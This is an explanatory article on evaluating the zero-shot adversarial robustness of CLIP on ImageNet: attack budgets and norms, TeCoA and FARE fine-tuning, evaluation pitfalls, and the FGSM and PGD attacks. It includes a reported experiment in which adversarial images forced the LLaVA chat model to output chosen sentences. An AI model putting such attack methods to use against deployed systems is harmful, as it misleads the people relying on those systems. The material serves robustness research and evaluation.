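# Measuring zero-shot adversarial robustness on ImageNet: attack budgets, evaluation protocols and comparability across papers

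## What robust accuracy on ImageNet measures

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, to make an image classifier mislabel it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such alterations. Researchers usually express it as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has changed them within a fixed limit. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images are unaltered.

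Much recent work measures the robust accuracy of CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP can classify images from the class names alone, without training on labeled examples of the task. This is called zero-shot classification, and resistance to attack in this setting is called zero-shot adversarial robustness.

ImageNet-1k, a standard source of test images, is the dataset of a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version whose classes have stayed the same since 2012. This version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images, with one correct label per image. The organizers kept the test labels secret, so researchers who score their own models use the validation images. Some classes are very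 similar, including 120 breeds of dog, and a small perturbation can be enough to change a model's prediction from one breed to another.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Take a classifier $f$ and test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes open to the attacker, for example every change that moves no color channel of any pixel by more than 4 of its 255 steps (written 4/255). The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

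$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta\big]$$

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. This condition is difficult to meet because the number of allowed changes is astronomical. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

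Robust accuracy depends on both how often the model classifies clean images correctly and how hard it is for an attack to change those correct answers. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended models, makes this point when it introduces the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. If one model has 75% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and another has 50% and 40%, the attack succeeds on 30 of every 75 correctly classified images for the first model (40%) and 10 of every 50 for the second (20%). The second model is more resistant to the attack but has lower robust accuracy, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy.

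### Why the reported number is an upper bound

Nobody can try every change in $\Delta$. As *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, points out, computing exact robust accuracy for the usual budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators run an attack instead, which is a search through $\Delta$ that tries a limited number of changes. If the search finds a change that fools the model, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The evaluator counts the image as robust either way, so

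$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attack used.}$$

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states the same inequality for the loss and defines "obscurity" as the harm an attacker could do minus the harm a particular attack did. The paper also shows how large this gap can be. When stronger attacks replaced the kind used in the defenses' original papers, the accuracy of three ImageNet defenses at a budget of 2/255 fell from 15% to 0%, from 36% to less than 1%, and from 75% to 0%.

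The problem extends beyond those older defenses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, often by more than 10%.

Weak attacks overestimate robust accuracy. A larger test set makes a measurement of clean accuracy more precise, but it does not correct this bias. Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a given image can fool the model, but *RobustBench* excludes them because they often greatly underestimate robustness. If one paper reports 45% under a weak attack and another reports 40% under a strong one, these figures don't show which model is more robust, because both are upper bounds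 and the first may be much further above the true value.

### How CLIP becomes a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length for both. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of true pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings; it is 1 when they point the same way.)

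Zero-shot classification reuses this matching ability:

1. Write one sentence, or prompt, for each class, such as "A photo of a lynx." ImageNet needs 1,000 of them.
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder once and store the 1,000 text embeddings.
3. Run the test image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding. These are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

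The wording of the prompts affects zero-shot accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a ..." before the class name, and another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. A class name alone can be ambiguous, since ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. With both changes, their best model reached 76.2% clean accuracy.

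In symbols, with $\phi$ for the image encoder, $\psi$ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the prompt of class $k$, the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big).$$

When the prompts are fixed, the text encoder's outputs $\psi(t_k)$ are constants, so the classifier is an image encoder followed by a fixed linear layer on normalized features. Radford and colleagues describe the prediction layer as a multinomial logistic regression classifier, the same kind used in ordinary ImageNet networks. The scores are differentiable in the pixels, so an attacker with access to the weights can compute which pixel changes lower the correct score and raise a wrong one, without an attack designed for vision-language models. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied two standard attacks from AutoAttack to undefended CLIP with the ViT-L/14 image encoder, reducing its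 ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255.

The text prompts are part of a zero-shot classifier, so an image is adversarial only relative to them. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that images made to fool CLIP under plain cosine similarity may fail to fool it when the similarity is computed with richer text descriptions. An evaluator who attacks with one set of prompts and scores with another can therefore unintentionally overstate robustness.

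### A toy example with three classes

Suppose there are only three classes and the image shows a tabby cat. The similarities below are invented.

| Prompt | Original image | After a weak attack | After a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a tabby cat." | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.255 |
| "A photo of a lynx." | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| "A photo of a school bus." | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.181 |
| Prediction | tabby cat | tabby cat | lynx |

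No similarity has moved by more than 0.015, yet the prediction has flipped because the top two classes were only 0.020 apart to start with. An evaluator who ran only the weak attack would wrongly count this image as robust.

CLIP multiplies the similarities by a temperature factor, which its training capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. With a factor of 100, the probability of "tabby cat" is 88% for the original image, 79% after the weak attack and 33% after the strong one. The factor turns small differences in angle into large differences in confidence, but it doesn't change which class ranks first or whether a given image counts as correct.

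### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, as a min-max problem. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$ that is large when the model is wrong,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these changed images, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the two steps alternate batch by batch.

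The inner problem has no exact solution either, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then returns to the allowed set. On small images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The caveat about measurement therefore also applies to training, since the model learns to withstand only the changes that the inner search finds.

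Adversarial fine-tuning applies this scheme to a model that already exists. For CLIP, two losses have shaped most of what followed.

Mao, Geng and colleagues, in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, a paper of the 2023 ICLR conference, proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). As Schlarmann and colleagues write it out, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(z)}},$$

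where $z$ is the attacked image, $y$ its correct class and $K$ the number of classes. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review, presents this as a shift from classifying attacked images correctly to keeping images and texts aligned. With fixed prompts the two come to much the same thing: this is ordinary cross-entropy with similarities as the scores. In the toy example, TeCoA would train the encoder until the attacked picture was again closer to "tabby cat" than to "lynx". It preserves the match between an attacked image and the name of its class, for the classes in the training set.

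Schlarmann and colleagues name two consequences of using this loss. It includes only texts from the ImageNet class list, so fine-tuning can distort the embedding with respect to other texts. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so the length can change arbitrarily. This matters for larger systems that take the raw embedding as input.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

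$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original, frozen CLIP encoder, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single channel. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Because FARE preserves the original embedding, it preserves CLIP's mistakes as well as its abilities. If the original model classified a picture of a lynx as a tabby cat, FARE would train the new encoder to do the same.

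Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why a small distance suffices. If two image embeddings lie a distance $d$ apart and the longer one has length $\ell$, their cosine similarities to any text differ by at most $2d/\ell$. If $\ell = 10$ and $d = 0.04$, each similarity in the toy example could move by at most 0.008. The gap of 0.020 could then shrink by at most 0.016, so "tabby cat" would stay in first place. Schlarmann and colleagues state the bound for clean images, but it also covers attacked images because the algebra holds for any two vectors.

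Both methods were trained on ImageNet with the ViT-L/14 encoder. All values are percentages. The column heads give the attack budgets used in testing, and the last column gives the average clean accuracy over 13 other datasets.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 |
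| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 |

The pattern fits the two losses. TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet labels, leads on ImageNet, and at 2/255 it beats the original model on clean images. On the other datasets it loses far more clean accuracy than FARE. Among the models trained at 4/255, TeCoA leads by 11 points on ImageNet at that budget but averages 31.9% on the other 13 datasets, against 32.4% for FARE, so which method is more robust depends on the dataset. Robust classifiers other than CLIP also lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones and finds that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but remains substantial.

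Current methods still use these two ingredients. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) calls cross-entropy on a labeled dataset the de facto standard and replaces it with a loss that matches attacked web images to their captions. It also adds terms that constrain the embeddings and predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far the image embedding drifts, using a constraint derived from the original text encoder.

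### The choices behind a number

A sentence such as "the model has 40% robust accuracy" has no definite meaning until its author has settled six things.

- The budget. TeCoA (4/255) in the table above scores 60.6% or 44.3%, depending only on how far the attacker may go.
- The attack, including its number of steps. *AGFT* (2026) trains with 2 steps of PGD and tests with 20, along with AutoAttack and one other attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) tests with 100 steps and with AutoAttack, at 1/255.
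- The training data. *AGFT* fine-tunes on ImageNet itself, the confidence-weighting paper on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes.
- The prompts, both for the attack and for the scoring.
- The test images: all 50,000 or a sample, and ImageNet alone or an average over many datasets. The headline 38.39% in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* is an average over datasets and over three attacks, so it is not an ImageNet figure at all.
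- The baseline. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA recipe used 2-step PGD for 10 epochs at 1/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from 10-step PGD, 2 epochs and a different optimizer. Two papers can both claim to beat "TeCoA" and have beaten different models.

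## Perturbation norms and budgets

A perturbation budget consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change to an image, and a number, ε, which is the largest size the attacker is allowed. A figure such as 4/255 is ambiguous unless the norm is stated, although in work on CLIP it nearly always refers to the ℓ∞ norm.

Evaluation code usually represents each color channel of each pixel as a value between 0 and 1, so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of these values, the three common norms are

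$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

Suppose an attacker changes two pixel values in an image, one by 0.03 and the other by −0.04. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.07. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker can alter every value in the image by the full amount. ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets limit a total across all values, so the attacker must choose between tiny changes everywhere and large changes in a few places. Under all three norms, the altered values must stay between 0 and 1.

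On ImageNet, researchers mostly use ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which limit the change to each pixel value. ℓ2 budgets are larger numbers, typically 3, because they limit the total size of the perturbation across the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested ordinary supervised classifiers with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

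### The origins of 1/255 and 4/255

Mao and colleagues introduced the 1/255 budget to CLIP research, training the original TeCoA model at that value. They describe the perturbations they study as imperceptible, and *Navigating the Trade-off* credits them with showing that a change of at most 1/255 is enough to make CLIP misclassify an image. This is the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store.

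Undefended CLIP fails at perturbations well below 1/255. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, took 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that fooled each model. With an iterative gradient attack, the median was about 0.001, or a quarter of an 8-bit step, for CLIP with each of six image encoders, compared with 0.002 to 0.004 for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

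Later papers kept the budget of 1/255. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it for both training and testing. It is still the default in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), which also uses 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

The budget of 4/255 comes from supervised ImageNet work. Singh and colleagues call it the standard radius and compare their classifiers with models from seven other papers, all trained at 4/255. The RobustBench leaderboard also uses it. It was not always standard, and in 2018 Uesato and colleagues attacked ImageNet defenses at 2/255. Singh, Croce and Hein later applied 4/255 to CLIP as co-authors of the FARE paper, which also calls it standard for ImageNet. Neither paper gives another basis for the number, so the main argument for it is comparability with earlier results.

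Visibility is only a rough guide for choosing a budget. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, changes of 2/255 are completely imperceptible, while an attentive user could notice 4/255. Singh and colleagues write that even changes larger than 4/255 might be imperceptible. Neither paper cites a viewing experiment for its claim. Visibility also depends on the image, since noise is easier to see on a plain sky than on grass.

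Schlarmann and colleagues give a practical reason for training at 4/255 rather than 2/255. They attacked LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder, and tried to force it to output one of six exact sentences, using 25 images for each. At an attack budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against undefended CLIP and none succeeded against the robust encoders. At 4/255, 5 attempts succeeded against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and 3 against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, but none succeeded against the two encoders trained at 4/255.

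### Converting between norms

An image of 224×224 pixels with three channels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon .$$

An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1 on a 224×224 RGB image. At 336×336 pixels, the input size of the largest CLIP model, an image has 338,688 values and the same budget allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 9.1.

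| ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 length, 224×224 | Largest ℓ2 length, 336×336 | Largest ℓ1 length, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 590 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1,181 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 2,361 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 4,722 |

An ℓ2 budget of 3 spread evenly over a 224×224 image allows a change of 3/388 = 0.0077 per value, or about 2/255. The attacker can instead concentrate the same budget by changing about a quarter of the values by 4/255, or by turning three black pixels fully white (nine values, each changed by 1). An ℓ1 budget of 75 allows only 0.13/255 per value when spread evenly, but is enough to turn 25 black pixels white.

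An ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allow different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. Turning one black pixel white is within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change by 4/255, which gives a perturbation with twice the ℓ2 norm that the ℓ2 budget allows.

### Why length does not measure difficulty

The longest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, roughly twice the ℓ2 budget of 3. This doesn't mean the ℓ∞ budget is twice as hard to withstand, because the longest allowed change is not necessarily the most harmful one.

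A linear approximation shows what matters instead. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's, taken with respect to the image. A small change $\delta$ moves the gap by about $g \cdot \delta$, so the most that an attacker can take off it is

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1 \ \text{under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon\|g\|_2 \ \text{under } \ell_2, \qquad \varepsilon\|g\|_\infty \ \text{under } \ell_1 .$$

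For a 224×224 image, the ratio $\|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2$ of the gradient $g$ can lie anywhere between 1 and 388. It is higher when the gradient is spread over the whole image than when a few pixels dominate. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 does more damage than an ℓ2 budget of 3 only if this ratio exceeds 191, so which budget does more damage depends on the model and the image.

Singh and colleagues' measurements support this. All the models below were trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, and ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks were used only in testing. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the ViT models are vision transformers. The "stem" is the first part of the network, which turns pixels into features. A convolutional stem does this with overlapping filters, while the usual stem of a ViT or ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate patches. Values are robust accuracy in percent.

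| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| ViT-S | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

The maximum ℓ2 length of a perturbation does not by itself determine how difficult an attack budget is. An ℓ∞ budget that allows ℓ2 lengths up to 6.1 is not always harder than an ℓ2 budget of 2. Moving from the ℓ∞ budget to the ℓ2 budget lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 33.2% to 18.9%, while ViT-S's rises from 36.6% to 41.4%.

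The ranking of models also changes with the norm. ConvNeXt-T beats ViT-S by 12 points under ℓ∞ but loses by 3 points under ℓ2 and 7 under ℓ1. Giving ConvNeXt-T a convolutional stem adds less than 1 point under the ℓ∞ attack used in training and about 10 points under each of the other two. Heavy data augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3. These are supervised classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to CLIP, but they show that an ℓ∞ result is weak evidence of robustness under other norms.

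One remedy is to train against several norms at once, but Singh and colleagues note that this lowers performance under each norm compared with training against that norm alone.

### Resolution, resizing and cropping

With the ℓ∞ budget fixed, a larger image gives the attacker more values to change, but it also helps the classifier by showing more detail. Singh and colleagues measured which effect is larger for their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, which they trained only on 224×224 images at a budget of 4/255.

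| ℓ∞ budget | 224×224 | 256×256 | 288×288 | 320×320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At 2/255, the accuracy gained from a sharper image outweighs the accuracy lost to the stronger attack at every image size above 224. At 8/255, the loss is larger than the gain from 288 upward. At 4/255, using the best image size instead of the training size adds 1.2 points, so two evaluations of the same weights at the same budget can differ because of image size alone.

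Singh and colleagues consider direct comparison across resolutions acceptable for ℓ∞ but call it more subtle for ℓ2. A fixed ℓ2 budget allows a smaller change per value as the image grows. Keeping that change constant requires raising the budget in proportion to the side length, so a budget of 3 at 224×224 becomes 4.5 at 336×336. With this correction, higher resolution improves ℓ2 robustness only marginally.

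ImageNet photographs vary in size, so the evaluation code shrinks each one and crops it to a square before passing it to the model. The evaluator has to decide whether the attacker acts before or after this step. Attacks in this literature normally act on the cropped square, so the attacker controls exactly the values that enter the network.

When an attacker alters the original photograph, cropping discards any changes near the edges. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels, so a change that alternates between +4/255 and −4/255 from one pixel to the next may largely cancel out. If the averaging weights are all positive and sum to 1, no value in the final square image can change by more than ε, so an attacker who alters that image directly can make all the same changes. True robust accuracy is therefore at least as high under attacks on the original photograph as under attacks on the final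 image. CLIP's preprocessing uses bicubic interpolation, which has some negative weights, so a change can grow somewhat and the guarantee is only approximate.

Whether the attack perturbs the image before or after resizing matters most for claims about practical security. Someone who uploads a manipulated file perturbs it before resizing, and accuracy measured by attacking the resized, cropped image will usually underestimate the model's accuracy in that case. That measure is still better for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on the sizes of the original photographs.

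### Normalization and rounding

Two details of implementation can change the effective budget without leaving any trace in a paper's description of its method.

The first is channel normalization. Before an image enters CLIP, the code subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each channel and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

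CLIP's preprocessing divides each color channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.27 for all three channels. A change of 4/255 in pixel values becomes a change of about 15/255 after normalization. If the code applies a limit of 4/255 to the normalized values, the largest change in pixel units is 4/255 × 0.27, or about 1.1/255. The reported budget of 4/255 is then nearly four times the one tested.

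For TeCoA (4/255), this error would raise the reported robust accuracy by 16 points or more. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 44.3% at 4/255 and 60.6% at 2/255. True robust accuracy can't fall when the budget shrinks, so an equally thorough attack at 1.1/255 should leave at least about 60%. The error can also occur in training, where it produces a model with "4/255" in its name that was trained on perturbations of only about 1.1/255. A simple check is to convert the attacked images back to pixel values and measure the largest difference from the originals.

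Rounding also changes the perturbation, because attacks compute with fractional values and an ordinary image file stores whole steps. It can move a value by up to half a step, which is half the budget at 1/255 and an eighth of it at 4/255. At a budget of 1/255, a channel with the value 100 can only become 99, 100 or 101 in an 8-bit image. Even so, three options for each of 150,528 values give a number of possible images with about 71,800 digits.

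Rounding to 8-bit values can erase an attack on undefended CLIP. Wang, Jia and colleagues measured a median smallest adversarial change of about a quarter of a step, so saving such an image as an 8-bit file, rather than as fractional numbers, would restore every original value. This doesn't make CLIP safe at 1/255, because an attacker can use whole steps from the start.

Some standard settings automatically produce adversarial images that survive rounding. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (2025) trains with PGD at ε = 1/255 and a step size of 1/255, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* uses the same values. If PGD starts from the unaltered image and moves each value by the full step size, these settings let it change a value only by −1/255, 0 or +1/255, so rounding does not alter its output. PGD then never tests the fractional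 changes in between. AutoAttack adjusts its step size and does test them, which *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives as a reason it is the more powerful test.

To test whether an attack works in an uploaded image file, an evaluator should round the attacked images to whole pixel values and classify them again. Fractional values are fine for comparing models as long as both evaluations allow them. Rounding limits the perturbations an attacker can use, so a model can look more robust with rounding than without it, and the difference is likely to matter most at 1/255.

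### Accuracy as a function of ε

For each test image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the smallest budget at which some allowed change fools the model, with $r(x) = 0$ if the model is already wrong. Apart from ties at the boundary,

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \text{share of test images with } r(x) > \varepsilon .$$

Robust accuracy at a single budget is one point on a curve of accuracy against the budget ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. If two models' curves cross, which model looks better depends on the budget.

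This happens with the two TeCoA models of Schlarmann and colleagues. The last two columns below give the attack success rate, which can be calculated from the first three. All values are percentages.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Attack success, 2/255 | Attack success, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 22 | 53 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 19 | 41 |
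| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 38 | 78 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 26 | 53 |

TeCoA (2/255) leads TeCoA (4/255) by 5.0 points on clean images and 1.7 points under attack at 2/255, but trails by 7.0 points at 4/255. By linear interpolation, the two would be equal at about 2.4/255. The lead at 2/255 comes entirely from higher clean accuracy, since even at that budget the attack overturns a smaller share of TeCoA (4/255)'s correct answers. Two papers could therefore rank these models in opposite orders without either being wrong, if one tested only at 2/255 and the other only at 4/255.

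The ranking of the two FARE models reverses at a smaller test budget. On ImageNet, FARE (2/255) beats the FARE model trained at the larger budget by 3.8 points on clean images, but trails it by 6.3 points at 2/255, the budget FARE (2/255) was trained at, and by 16.7 points at 4/255. Training at the test budget therefore does not always give the best robust accuracy.

Singh and colleagues found a smaller effect of the training budget in supervised models. Their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained only at 4/255, scores 30.4% at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised its score to 33.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%. Even without the extra training, it beat XCiT-L, an older transformer that was trained at 8/255 from the start and scores 28.7%. Robustness depends on more than the training budget, so the budget can't replace a direct measurement.

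Some papers report several budgets, but they differ in whether the model stays fixed as the budget changes. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* measures the ImageNet accuracy of fixed models at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. For a TeCoA model, accuracy fell faster on augmented test images than on ordinary ones as the budget grew, which results at a single budget would not have shown. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* trains a separate model for each of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and tests each at its own training budget. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* does the same at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

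Accuracy appears to decline less as the budget grows when each model is tested only at the budget it was trained for. In the table above, FARE falls from 46.1% at 2/255 to 33.3% at 4/255 under this matched testing, a loss of 12.8 points, while the fixed model FARE (2/255) falls to 16.6%, a loss of 29.5 points. The matched figures are useful to someone who knows the attacker's budget and can train for it. A deployed model has one set of weights, and its operator can't control the attacker's budget, so the fixed-model figures describe deployment better.

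Models trained at 1/255 need this test most, because their training budget is the smallest in use. *Navigating the Trade-off* lists limited robustness against larger perturbations among the weaknesses of TeCoA. *TIMA* (2024) studies the problem directly through the logit margin, which captures how far an attack shifts an image away from its correct text. It defines the margin shift as the difference between the margin at a larger test budget and the margin at the training budget of 1/255:

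$$\Delta\gamma_i^{(\varepsilon)} = \gamma_i^{(\varepsilon)} - \gamma_i^{(1/255)} .$$

An image that is still classified correctly under attack at 1/255, but only by a small margin, is likely to be misclassified at a slightly larger budget. Accuracy at 1/255 counts it the same as an image with a large margin.

There is a strong case for reporting accuracy as a curve over budgets, and doing so takes only modest extra work. If a paper gave clean accuracy and tested the same model with the same attack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, readers could compare it with both the CLIP work at 1/255 and the supervised work at 4/255. These budgets are still too coarse for undefended CLIP, which loses most of its accuracy below 1/255.

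A curve also reveals some failed attacks. If measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack has missed perturbations that work at the smaller budget and are still allowed at the larger one. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can get more than one ImageNet class right, or 0.1% of the validation images. Measured accuracy well above 0.1% at this budget means the attack is failing.

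### Attacks outside the norm budgets

Norm budgets limit attacks to faint changes. Many changes that leave an image clear to a person are large in every norm, so robust accuracy at 4/255 doesn't measure robustness to them.

CLIP is especially prone to typographic attacks, in which the attacker writes a misleading word on the image. Wang, Jia and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-T, by picking a wrong class at random for each validation image and adding its name at eight places. They report an average performance drop of 34.7% for CLIP and find it much more vulnerable than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They attribute this to neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a concept and to its written name. The attack needs no gradients or other access to the model, but its perturbations can be large. If the letters turn 1% of a 224×224 image from black to white, the change has an ℓ2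 norm of 39, more than six times the largest ℓ2 norm possible under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

Patch attacks let the attacker change the pixels in a small area by any amount, as a sticker on an object would. A 32×32 patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image and can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 55. Singh and colleagues cite comparisons of normally trained transformers and ResNets in which the ranking of the two depended on whether the attack was norm-bounded or a patch.

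## How attacks search the budget

An attack on a classifier combines a loss with a rule for changing the image so that the loss goes up. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If an image has class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and its correct class is $y$, then

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

White-box attacks compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the loss.

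### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, no ℓ∞ attack could raise it more than a single full-budget step along the sign of the gradient. Real losses are nonlinear, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it at points farther away.

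PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $P$ maps the perturbation back into the budget. Under ℓ∞, $P$ limits the change in each pixel value to ε. Under ℓ2, PGD steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and $P$ shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

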